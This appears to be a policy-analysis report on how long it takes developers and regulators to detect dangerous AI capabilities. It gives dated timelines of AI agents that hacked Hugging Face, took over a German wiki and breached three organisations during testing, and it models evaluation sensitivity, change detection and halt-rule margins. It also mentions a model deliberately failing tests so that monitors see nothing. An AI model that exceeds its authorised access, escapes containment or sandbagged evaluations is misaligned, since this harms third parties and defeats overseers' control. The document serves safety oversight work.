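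Regulators may also learn of a capability before they can check it. From 7 April, any agency could read about the model's hacking skills in the system card, so D3 was no later than that day for all of them. But agencies without access to the model had to take Anthropic's measurements on trust. CISA, which helps defend American networks, reportedly still had no access two weeks later. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, EU institutions were still pressing for access to Mythos when OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new OpenAI model. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, "if needed", once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. If a regulator wants its own test results before it orders a halt, training could continue for months after D3.

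### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The record of the Hugging Face break-in is much fuller, because OpenAI published a technical report that times the main events to the minute.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team, at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue | On-call responders |
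| 4–5 July | A server fails, and an investigation finds that it has been compromised | Incident responders |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | |
| 8 July | The activity that leads to the break-in begins | Nobody, as far as is known |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as is known |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
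| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to stop the evaluation | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training the main model involved | |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models had carried out the attack.

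The company moved quickly after the alert on 19 July. Staff began stopping the evaluation within six hours and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Nearly all of the delay came earlier, whichever date the count starts from:

| Start of the count | Days to the alert on 19 July | Days to the end of training on 25 July |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: unauthorised internet access | 54 | 60 |
| 27 June: first alert | 22 | 28 |
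| 5 July: compromised server found | 14 | 20 |
| 8 July: activity leading to the break-in | 11 | 17 |

The 54-day figure relies partly on hindsight. An internal team saw unauthorised internet access in May, but OpenAI has not published how many other oddities its staff saw that spring and rightly ignored. If there were hundreds, a careful team might still have missed this one. The 22-day delay is harder to excuse, because responders had much of the relevant evidence and misjudged what it meant. On 27 June, they investigated the alert, traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run did not need to stop. The 11-day figure is too favourable to the company because it leaves out both of these earlier chances. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

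Outsiders have checked only part of this timeline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers only 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later. They were not asked to confirm OpenAI's own report. The May dates therefore come only from OpenAI, although a company trying to mislead people would be unlikely to choose dates that make it look slower.

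D0 is unknown here too, but it was no later than 26 June, when, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents took administrator control of an internal server during a hacking evaluation.

The European Commission learned of OpenAI's incident soon after OpenAI understood what had happened. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters on 31 July that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before going public. The officials gave no dates, but OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, so the Commission was presumably told on one of those two days (D3). If so, the detection lag was at least 24 days, and faster notice would have shortened it by at most a day.

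That conclusion depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. On 5 July, responders found the compromised server, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the vulnerability. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of what the agents had been doing. If the law treated the responders' knowledge as the company's, as HIPAA does with hospital staff, D2 would arguably be 5 July, and OpenAI would have taken 15 or 16 days to tell the regulator.

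OpenAI believes its newer monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That means 10 July at the latest, nine days before the alert that stopped the evaluation. The estimate is plausible, but it concerns an incident OpenAI had already studied in detail, and the system may do worse on a new one. An earlier alert also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they did not. OpenAI is now writing rules on what kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and to whom, which addresses that failure more directly than earlier alerts would.

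### Incidents found by looking back

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement and apparently because of it, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates these incidents to between April and July and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic told the public on 30 July.

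Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. The incident happened in April, but without the exact day, the review could have begun anywhere from 84 to 113 days later. Anthropic then took at most a week to find the incidents and inform the Commission.

Two of the three affected organisations said they had not noticed the break-ins, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. By contrast, Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems five days after it began.

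These three months measure how long Anthropic took to notice an event rather than a capability. It already knew that its models could hack, and had said so publicly about Mythos Preview on 7 April. Even without the incidents, a regulator with a threshold for hacking ability could have known that a Claude model might have crossed it, but only the incidents would have shown that Anthropic's test environments did not reliably contain such models.

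In the third case of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. They used it in May and June, and outsiders did not notice until late August, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after the story became public. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the Commission had an incident report from the company by 7 September. That date was 99 to 129 days after the activity began, depending on the day in May it started.

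It is unclear how much of that time passed before OpenAI itself knew. According to a Reuters report carried in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), OpenAI's leaders knew for weeks during the fallout from Hugging Face and said nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI knew even before the Hugging Face break-in. His evidence includes visits to the wiki from computers with OpenAI addresses just before all activity there stopped. The visits are suggestive, but they don't show who at OpenAI knew or what they understood. If he is right, and OpenAI told the Commission only when it confirmed the story publicly, at least eight weeks passed between D2 and D3.

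The Commission could settle part of this by publishing the date of the report. Its spokesman declined to give the date, according to The Next Web, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the AI Act's "without undue delay" standard.

A published filing date may be later than D3, the date the regulator learned of the incident, so delays calculated from filing dates can be too long. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about another OpenAI security incident, called RubyGems, and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

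### The five dates side by side

For an incident, D0 in the table below is the latest day the models could have acquired the ability or tendency they showed.

| Case | D0: present | D1: test run | D2: developer recognises it | D3: regulator learns | D4: training stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, by 14 March 2023 | No halt |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, by 7 April 2026 | Unknown, by 7 April 2026 | No halt reported |
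| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unknown, by 26 June 2026 | By 26 June | 20 July, or arguably 5 July | 20 or 21 July | 25 July |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Unknown, by the end of April 2026 | April | 23 to 30 July | Unknown, by 30 July | Unknown, but a temporary halt followed |
| German wiki | Unknown, by the end of May 2026 | No test | Unknown | Unknown, by 7 September | Unknown |

In the two cases with enough dates to compare the stages, the longest stage was between D1, when an evaluation produced clear evidence, and D2, when the company understood that evidence. It took 24 days at OpenAI and at least 84 days at Anthropic. After that, the regulator heard within one day in OpenAI's case and within seven days in Anthropic's.

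In both cases the evidence was already in the companies' logs and transcripts, so testing more often would not have helped. The companies needed someone who knew what to look for and whose job was to read those records promptly. If Anthropic had reviewed its transcripts every week, it could have found the April incident within days instead of months. A regulator could require weekly reviews without deciding which tests a developer should run.

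A shorter notification deadline would have made little difference in these two cases, but it would have mattered in others, such as OpenAI's month-long wait to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Most of the delay over the wiki may also have come after OpenAI knew. For Mythos Preview, the gap between Anthropic recognizing that the model was unusually capable and any government first hearing of it may have been anywhere from almost nothing to six weeks. The false tip to the Philadelphia police fits the pattern of the two better-documented cases. Slow recognition is therefore the more common problem in this small group, but slow reporting also occurs.

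### Delays that nobody can measure yet

The table includes only capabilities that somebody has found, so it omits ongoing delays. This makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

A list of known cases tends to understate the average delay, because it leaves out capabilities that regulators have not yet learned of. Suppose that two dangerous capabilities emerge on the first day of every month, and regulators learn of one after a month and the other after ten months. A researcher who lists the year's known cases on 31 December will find eleven of the fast ones and only two of the slow ones, those from January and February. The average delay in that list is about 2.4 months, while the true average is 5.5. This bias, which statisticians call right truncation, is worst when the cases are recent, and four of the five in the table are from 2026.

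Waiting another year would add more of the cases that are slow to surface, but not the capabilities that nobody ever finds, and there is no good estimate of how many of those exist. Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked Anthropic how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, and whether the company had told any government body. Anthropic's reply did not address the question, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Without that number, it is unclear whether the known incidents are most of the total or a small fraction of it.

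The way these cases were found suggests that others are still undiscovered. Anthropic found its oldest incident only because it reviewed its records just after a rival had disclosed a similar failure. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two researchers found the wiki activity by searching the open web, which was possible because the agents had left thousands of edits on a public site. The same search would have missed activity on a private server.

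The table also depends on which companies publish accounts of their failures. All five cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both published detailed ones. Other developers may have had fewer incidents, looked less hard for them, or disclosed less, so a company's absence from the table is not evidence that its delays were short.

Even for a known incident, the dates show when a model used an ability, not when it acquired it. A Claude model could reach a real organisation only because Anthropic's test environments were misconfigured. If they had been configured correctly, the model would have had the same skill, but no incident would have revealed it. If one of the models involved in April had acquired that skill in February, its detection lag would be about two months longer than the incident dates suggest. The dates of users' late discoveries have the same limitation.

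Hindsight can make measured delays too long, because investigators who know how an incident ended can search the logs for the first odd entry and start counting there. OpenAI's timeline goes back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the internal server. Counting from that date would give 90 days to the alert on 19 July, but an engineer could not have inferred from the file that a model could break into Hugging Face. The choice of starting date changes the delay in this case by several weeks. The error from missing cases could be much larger, because if a capability emerged last year and nobody has found it, its delay is still growing.

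## What do mathematical models predict about detection lag?

A mathematical model can include capabilities that a list of known cases leaves out, because researchers can use it to estimate how many capabilities tests will detect late or miss, given assumptions about how sensitive the tests are. Two published models deal specifically with AI evaluations. A much older result from statistics shows a limit on how quickly any monitor can detect a change without raising too many false alarms.

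### Danger on a single scale

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Bova, Di Stefano and Han place all dangerous capabilities on one scale. In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. Each test targets one level, and an AI system always fails tests above its own level. Evaluators estimate the system's danger as the highest level that any test has shown, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

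The tests' sensitivity, *k*, is the rate at which they reveal danger as a system climbs the scale. If *k* is 0.5, the tests have about a 5% chance of revealing the danger in each tenth of a level that the system climbs. There are 50 such tenths between levels 5 and 10, so the chance that the tests reveal nothing along the way is about 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. With ever finer slices, this product becomes an exponential:

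chance of missing the crossing = exp(−*k* × *L*),

where *L* is the range tested above the threshold. With *k* = 0.5 and *L* = 5, the chance is 8.2%.

The average lag follows from the same reasoning. If danger rises by one level per time step, the chance that nobody has noticed the crossing after *t* steps is exp(−*kt*). Among the crossings that the tests do catch, the average lag is

1/*k* − *L* / (exp(*kL*) − 1).

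The first term is the average wait on a scale with no upper end. The second term corrects for crossings that the tests never detect, which would have had the longest lags.

Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Setting *k* to 2 and 0.5 reproduces their results. They then let the sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators could not afford to build harder tests.

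| Tests | Missed, *k* = 2 | Average lag, *k* = 2 | Missed, *k* = 0.5 | Average lag, *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive up to level 10 | Under 0.01% | 0.50 steps | 8% | 1.55 steps |
| Sensitivity of 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 0.47 steps | 41% | 1.27 steps |

The average lag is shorter in the second row, even though the tests are less sensitive, because many of the slow detections have become misses and the average excludes misses. A regulator that judged its tests only by the crossings they caught would therefore prefer the worse set. If each miss counts as a delay of five steps, the average for the less sensitive tests rises from 1.8 steps to 2.8.

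Tests must extend well beyond the threshold. To miss only 1% of crossings, the more sensitive tests have to cover 2.3 levels above it and the less sensitive ones 9.2. The harder tests give evaluators more chances to notice a system that the first few missed. If the regulator raised the threshold to level 8 without funding better tests, both weakened sets of tests would miss 82% of crossings.

Those further chances come late, though, because a test at level 8 can't catch a system at level 5.5. A short lag depends on sensitive tests just above the threshold. Bova and colleagues show this by swapping the rates, making the tests weak up to level 6 and strong above it. With *k* = 2 in the upper range, the tests eventually catch nearly every crossing, but the average lag rises from 0.5 steps to 1.4.

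Evaluators with a limited budget also have to choose between tests near the threshold and tests near the level that systems have already reached. If they fund only tests near the threshold, they may not see a system approaching it and will have little time to prepare. If they fund only tests near the current level, their estimates fall further behind as systems improve. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between the two, and warn that starting late raises costs because evaluators then have to build the same tests in less time, knowing less about the trend.

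### How much weight the miss rates can bear

The sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Bova and colleagues considered deriving them from Apollo Research's tests for scheming and METR's software tests, but found the results too hard to convert. A published evaluation usually gives the share of tasks a system passed, not the chance that the tests would reveal a danger if it were there. Experiments like those with password-locked models might give a rough figure, since the researchers know what they hid and can count how often evaluators find it.

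The formula also assumes that failures at different levels are independent, but tests that use the same methods tend to share blind spots. Suppose a developer's methods have a sensitivity of 0.9 for half of all dangerous capabilities and 0.1 for the other half. The average is still 0.5, but the tests now miss 31% of crossings instead of 8%.

Using a single scale is another large simplification. Bova and colleagues expect the greatest risks to come from systems that combine several abilities, such as long-term planning and scheming. If a threat requires two abilities and evaluators must detect both to recognise it, an 8% chance of missing each ability becomes about a 16% chance of missing the threat, even if the tests are independent.

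The absence of false positives matters when evaluators take the highest level that any test has shown as their estimate, because a single false pass is then enough to inflate it. If they ran 100 independent tests above a system's true level, each with a 1% chance of a false pass, there would be a 63% chance of at least one false pass.

In these equations, if danger rose by two levels per step instead of one, every lag would halve, but the system would be just as far past the threshold when tests detected the danger. This is because the equations assume that evaluators run each test as soon as a system might pass it. If evaluators test on fixed dates instead, faster progress takes the system further past the threshold between tests.

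Test sensitivity is unlikely to stay constant either. Bova and colleagues simulate a market in which competition leads developers to cut spending on new tests. The early tests give accurate estimates for a while, but stop doing so just as systems reach the threshold. Regulators who had seen accurate estimates for years would have little reason to expect the failure.

### When the hardest tests cost the most

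Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, replaces the abstract scale with METR's time horizon, the length of task a system completes half the time. He assumes this horizon doubles every seven months and simulates a round of tests every three months from 2025 to 2030. In METR's data, a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run.

A full evaluation in this simulation includes tasks that the system completes 10% to 90% of the time. Evaluators who can't afford all of them drop the hardest first. Suppose a system has a time horizon of eight hours, and a full evaluation covers tasks from one hour to 64, with the same number of tasks in each doubling of length. A fraction *f* of the full budget then pays for tasks of up to 1 + 63*f* hours. Half the budget covers tasks of up to about 32 hours, but a tenth covers only those up to about seven, so the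 evaluators have no tasks as long as the system's time horizon.

The threshold is a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, which is about 291 hours, or more than seven 40-hour working weeks. Bova compares two ways of judging whether a system has reached it.

One is a weighted score, which he considers close to current practice. Evaluators multiply the success rate at each level of difficulty by the difficulty and add up the results. Difficulty here is the base-2 logarithm of the human time in seconds, so it rises by one whenever the task length doubles. The following invented results are for a system exactly at the threshold:

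| Human time | Difficulty | Success rate | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | 17 | 90% | 15.3 |
| 73 hours | 18 | 81% | 14.6 |
| 146 hours | 19 | 68% | 12.9 |
| 291 hours | 20 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 583 hours | 21 | 32% | 6.7 |
| 1,165 hours | 22 | 19% | 4.2 |
| 2,330 hours | 23 | 10% | 2.3 |

The total is 66, so a regulator using this test would set the pass mark there. (In Bova's simulation it is about 62.5.) If evaluators can't afford to run the three hardest levels, the same system scores only 52.8 and seems safe. To score 66 on the shortened test, a system needs a time horizon about 3.5 times the threshold, which takes about another year if time horizons double every seven months. If evaluators also drop the 291-hour tasks, the highest possible score is 54, so no system can reach the pass mark.

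The alternative is METR's logistic estimator, which fits the curve METR uses to calculate time horizons. Without the three hardest levels, the curve is fitted to fewer points but still crosses 50% at 291 hours.

The simulation gave the same pattern. The weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. With less money, it detected the crossing late or, increasingly often, not at all before the simulation ended. The logistic estimator did not lag even after large budget cuts, and Bova recommends that evaluators use it more widely.

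That is good advice, but the simulation makes the logistic estimator look better than it is. The simulated systems succeed and fail according to the same kind of curve that the estimator fits, so it can safely extrapolate from easy tasks to hard ones. Real systems follow that curve less closely. When Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, his estimates predicted METR's results better.

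METR's experience suggests that logistic estimates also need hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set as nearly saturated. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. At a doubling time of 129 days, growing from the bottom of that range to the top would take about 15 months. Increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 helped, lowering the upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Bova's threshold is still 18 times the 16-hour limit beyond which METR considers the expanded set unreliable.

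Errors in the human times can also shift the estimates. METR averages only successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28–47%. If the higher figures are right and the doubling time is unchanged, systems reach any given threshold about 46 to 72 days earlier than METR estimates.

Neither estimator corrects for weak elicitation, which Bova leaves to future work. If poor tools halved the time horizon that evaluators measure, both methods would detect the crossing at least one doubling late, which is seven months at Bova's assumed pace. Evaluations also take no time in the simulation, while METR typically needs at least one to two weeks for each, partly because it has to repair broken tasks and check for cheating.

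Time horizons have also grown faster than the rate used in the simulation. From METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, the horizon would reach 291 hours in about 30 months if it doubled every 196 days, METR's original figure, and in less than 20 months if it doubled every 129 days. Faster growth also makes budgets run out sooner. If task costs rise in proportion to task length, a full evaluation costs 3.3 times as much after a year when horizons double every seven months, and 7.1 times as much when they double every 129 days. At that faster rate, a budget that covered the whole evaluation this year would cover only 14% of it next year, unless computing became cheaper. An evaluator who kept the same budget would face the conditions in which the weighted score failed.

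### Trading false alarms for delay

Neither of these models includes the extra delay that comes from avoiding false alarms. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, mostly for industrial quality control, under the name quickest change detection. A monitor watches a series of results whose probability distribution changes at an unknown moment, and has to detect the change quickly without raising too many false alarms.

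Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give an example in which the average of a series of noisy readings shifts after the 500th, by too little to see on a graph. An alarm set at one level goes off 60 readings later. Halving that level would detect the change sooner, but would also cause a false alarm at reading 112.

The method behind that example is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For each result, the monitor calculates the logarithm of how many times more likely the result is after the change than before it. It adds this value to a running total, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative. The monitor raises the alarm when the total reaches ln(*G*), where *G* is the average number of tests the regulator wants between false alarms.

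After the change, the total rises by an average of *D* per test. *D* measures how much information each test gives about whether the change has happened, and the average delay is roughly

ln(*G*) / *D* tests.

Nobody has measured *D* for a dangerous-capability test, so the pass rates in this example are only illustrative. Suppose a system that lacks a capability passes a quick test 10% of the time, through luck or scoring errors, and a system that has it passes 50% of the time. A pass adds ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, to the total, and a failure subtracts ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. Once the system has the capability, it passes half the tests on average, so the total rises by an average of about 0.51 per test.

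If the regulator wants an average of 1,000 tests between false alarms, the alarm threshold is 6.9. With *D* rounded to 0.5, reaching it takes about 14 tests. A developer testing weekly would need 14 weeks, longer than a 90-day training run. A rule that treated any single pass as proof would take only two tests on average, but it would raise a false alarm every ten tests.

| Average tests between false alarms (*G*) | Delay, *D* = 0.1 | Delay, *D* = 0.5 | Delay, *D* = 2 |
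|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 tests | 9 tests | 2 tests |
| 1,000 | 69 tests | 14 tests | 3 tests |
| 10,000 | 92 tests | 18 tests | 5 tests |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds four or five tests to the delay when *D* is 0.5, but 23 when *D* is 0.1. Doubling the information per test halves the delay at any false-alarm rate. Regulators therefore gain more from better tests than from tolerating more false alarms, unless a false alarm does very little harm. With weekly tests, *G* = 1,000 means one false alarm about every 19 years, which is stricter than most regulators would need for a single capability.

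But they would be watching many capabilities. If a developer ran a separate weekly test for each of 20 capabilities, there would be about one false alarm a year. To restore the original rate of false alarms, *G* would have to be 20,000 for each test, and the delay would grow from 14 tests to 20.

A cleverer way of combining test results would not shorten the delay much. Lorden (1971) proved in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* that simple rules such as CUSUM are close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that he judged each rule by its worst-case average delay. Later work proved that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by that standard. So if the assumptions hold, a developer who wants a shorter delay for the same false-alarm rate has to test more often or make each test more informative.

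The assumptions fit AI training only loosely. The basic theory treats the change as sudden, but a system usually keeps improving after it crosses a threshold. This should help the monitor, since the system passes later tests more easily and *D* rises. The theory also requires the monitor to know how results will look after the change, but nobody knows this for a capability that no earlier system has had. Xie and colleagues describe methods that consider a range of possibilities instead, but these take more computation and still depend on choosing a suitable range.

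The assumption that results are independent is a bigger problem, because developers mostly repeat the same methods. Some versions of CUSUM allow for dependent results, but they can't add information that the tests lack. In the extreme case, a system with the capability deliberately fails as often as one without it, so *D* is zero and the monitor raises the alarm no sooner than it would by chance.

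## How large a safety margin does a halt rule need?

Better tests can shorten detection lag but can't remove it. A halt rule therefore needs a trigger below the capability threshold, so that training stops before the model reaches it. The size of this margin depends on how much the model can improve before anyone stops training and how much of its ability the tests miss.

### Calculating the margin

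When the capability threshold is a time horizon, it is convenient to count the margin in doublings. A margin of one doubling puts the trigger at half the threshold, and a margin of two puts it at a quarter. The number of doublings needed is

*m* = (*I* + *d* + *n* + *s*) / *T* + log₂ *g* + log₂ *e*.

The first four terms are times in days:

- *I* is the interval between tests.
- *d* is the time a test takes, including analysis.
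- *n* is the time the developer takes to notify the regulator.
- *s* is the time the regulator and the engineers need to decide on a halt and stop the run.

*T* is the number of days the horizon takes to double. The elicitation gap, *g*, is 2 if the model can complete tasks twice as long as the tests suggest, and *e* is a similar factor for measurement error. The trigger is the capability threshold divided by 2^*m*.

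Suppose the threshold is 160 hours (four working weeks), the developer tests every 30 days, a test takes 21 days, the notice takes 15, and deciding and stopping take 14. These delays total 80 days, or 0.66 doublings if the horizon doubles every 122 days. A twofold elicitation gap adds one more doubling, for a total of 1.66, so the trigger should be set at about 51 hours, or about a third of the threshold.

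To check this, suppose that the day after a test, the model's horizon would measure just over 51 hours, when its real horizon is already 102 hours. Over the next 80 days the real horizon grows by a factor of 1.57, and training stops when it reaches 160 hours. The formula counts the whole interval between tests, rather than the average wait of half an interval, because a model can cross the threshold just after a test.

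If the horizon doubled every 61 days instead, the same 80 days would contain 1.31 doublings, and the trigger would fall to about 32 hours.

The example leaves out measurement error (*e* = 1). ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. Allowing for that in full would lower the trigger from 51 hours to 22. Whether to do so depends on why the regulator chose 160 hours as the threshold. If an earlier model with that measured horizon proved dangerous, the same error affects both the threshold and the trigger, and mostly cancels. If the regulator chose 160 hours because a month of skilled work seemed dangerous in principle, the error counts in full.

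Random error doesn't cancel. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the upper end of its interval was 66 hours, 5.5 times as high. To allow for an error that large, a regulator would have to set the trigger at about nine hours, which is below the estimate for Opus 4.6.

Choosing *T* is also hard because published doubling times compare released models, and a single model in training may improve much faster. Suppose a run takes a model from a 10-hour horizon to 160 hours in 90 days. That is four doublings, one every 22.5 days. With an 80-day lag, the formula puts the trigger at about seven hours. The model would already be past the trigger when the run began, so the regulator would have to decide beforehand whether to allow the run.

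### Which term is cheapest to shrink

The table shows how far the trigger could rise if the developer or the regulator improved one part of the process.

| Change | Trigger, *T* = 122 days | Trigger, *T* = 61 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 hours | 32 hours |
| Notice in 3 days instead of 15 | 54 hours | 37 hours |
| Decision and stopping in 2 days instead of 14 | 54 hours | 37 hours |
| Tests every 7 days instead of every 30 | 58 hours | 42 hours |
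| Elicitation gap of 1.5 instead of 2 | 68 hours | 43 hours |
| All four | 88 hours | 73 hours |

The notice and the stopping time are the easiest delays to shorten. A developer can prepare the form in advance, and the two sides can agree before training starts on who may order a halt and how engineers will carry it out. These changes remove 24 of the 80 days and need hardly any computing power or new research. Testing weekly saves slightly more time, but if each test takes 21 days, the developer needs three teams working at once.

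Closing the twofold elicitation gap offers the largest gain at the slower growth rate. It would allow a trigger of 102 hours even with the 80-day lag, whereas eliminating the lag but leaving the gap would allow only 80 hours. The lag becomes the larger problem only when the horizon doubles in less than 80 days.

Some of that gain is cheap. In AISI's hacking tests, a higher token limit multiplied the measured horizon by seven, for perhaps a few thousand dollars. Covering a sevenfold gap with a margin would lower the trigger to about 15 hours, so paying for the tokens is plainly better. Changing how evaluators calculate the result is also better, where that helps. In Bova's simulation, the logistic estimator removed the lag that tight budgets caused, with no extra tests. No amount of spending can close other parts of the gap in advance, such as the part due to scaffolds nobody has invented.

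### Why a fixed margin goes stale

Suppose a regulator sets the trigger at 51 hours and doesn't change it when the doubling time falls from 122 days to 61. A model that passes the trigger just after a test now reaches the 160-hour threshold on day 40. Training continues until day 80, when the horizon is about 250 hours. The margin has covered only half of the lag, even though the developer has met every deadline.

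Growth rates have changed this much within a few years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. With the lag and elicitation gap from the example, those rates give triggers of 61, 59 and 53 hours. The trigger falls slowly at first, then faster as the doubling time shortens.

Progress can also slow, which would leave a fixed margin too wide. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly.

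A rule could avoid both errors by fixing the formula instead of the number of hours. The regulator would publish a new doubling time and recalculate the trigger every quarter. METR's recent estimate of 129 days has an interval of 104 to 158 days, but that uncertainty moves the trigger only between 47 and 56 hours. ErnestScribbler warns that the doubling time itself could be biased because METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. Testing for that would require data that METR has not published.

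A bigger difficulty is that a measured growth rate is always out of date. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. He notes that Anthropic warned in its stock-market prospectus in October that it might not identify an acceleration until afterwards, and added a week later that this had already happened. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was also clear only from unreleased models, so the regulator would need confidential data or would have to assume a faster rate than the public one. The regulator could do this crudely by halving the public doubling time, which would lower the trigger in the example from 51 hours to 32.

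### What companies say about their own buffers

Among companies, Anthropic came closest to setting a numerical margin. Its first safety policy had a sixfold "scaling buffer" and required a test at every fourfold rise in effective compute. If the buffer was also measured in effective compute, compute could grow by a further factor of 1.5 after a test came due before using up the buffer. At ninefold growth a year, that would take 67 days, enough for the 50 days that testing, notice and stopping take in the example. At 81-fold growth, it would take only 34 days. A margin fixed in compute can therefore also become too small if growth speeds up, even though tests would come due sooner.

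Anthropic later admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict one. It relied on observation and rough estimates instead. The company considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

The thresholds in Anthropic's current policy have no numerical buffer, but in the one for automated AI research, a forecast can serve the same purpose. That threshold is met if Anthropic observes "or expect[s]" AI progress at double the previous rate, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase. According to Zinner, the company told investors in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The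 filing gives no date, no expected size for the acceleration and no description of the models, so outsiders can't tell how much warning the forecast provided.

Other companies have been less specific. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind promised early-warning tests with a buffer to cover the gap between rounds of testing, but did not give the buffer's size. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. A company has to define what is too dangerous before it can calculate how far below that level to stop, but they found that all twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because the companies used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

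### The nuclear precedent

For decades, nuclear inspectors have worked backwards from a time limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It starts from a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Examples are 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. It then estimates the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

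The conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary. The timeliness goals are the agency's long-standing targets for detecting the diversion of a significant quantity.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
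| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They are estimates for a country that already has every facility it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that an attacker has a good scaffold ready before the model can use it.

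*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The two don't match for metal, because a country could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the one-month detection time ended. The principle also allows longer detection times in countries where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

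A halt rule could borrow the idea of inspecting more often as the danger gets closer. At a doubling time of 122 days, a model with a measured horizon of five hours is more than a year from a 51-hour trigger, while one at 40 hours is about 43 days away. Monthly tests make more sense for the second model than for the first. Allowing longer intervals for trusted developers seems less wise, because a good record, though evidence of a country's intentions, is poor evidence of what a developer's next model can do.

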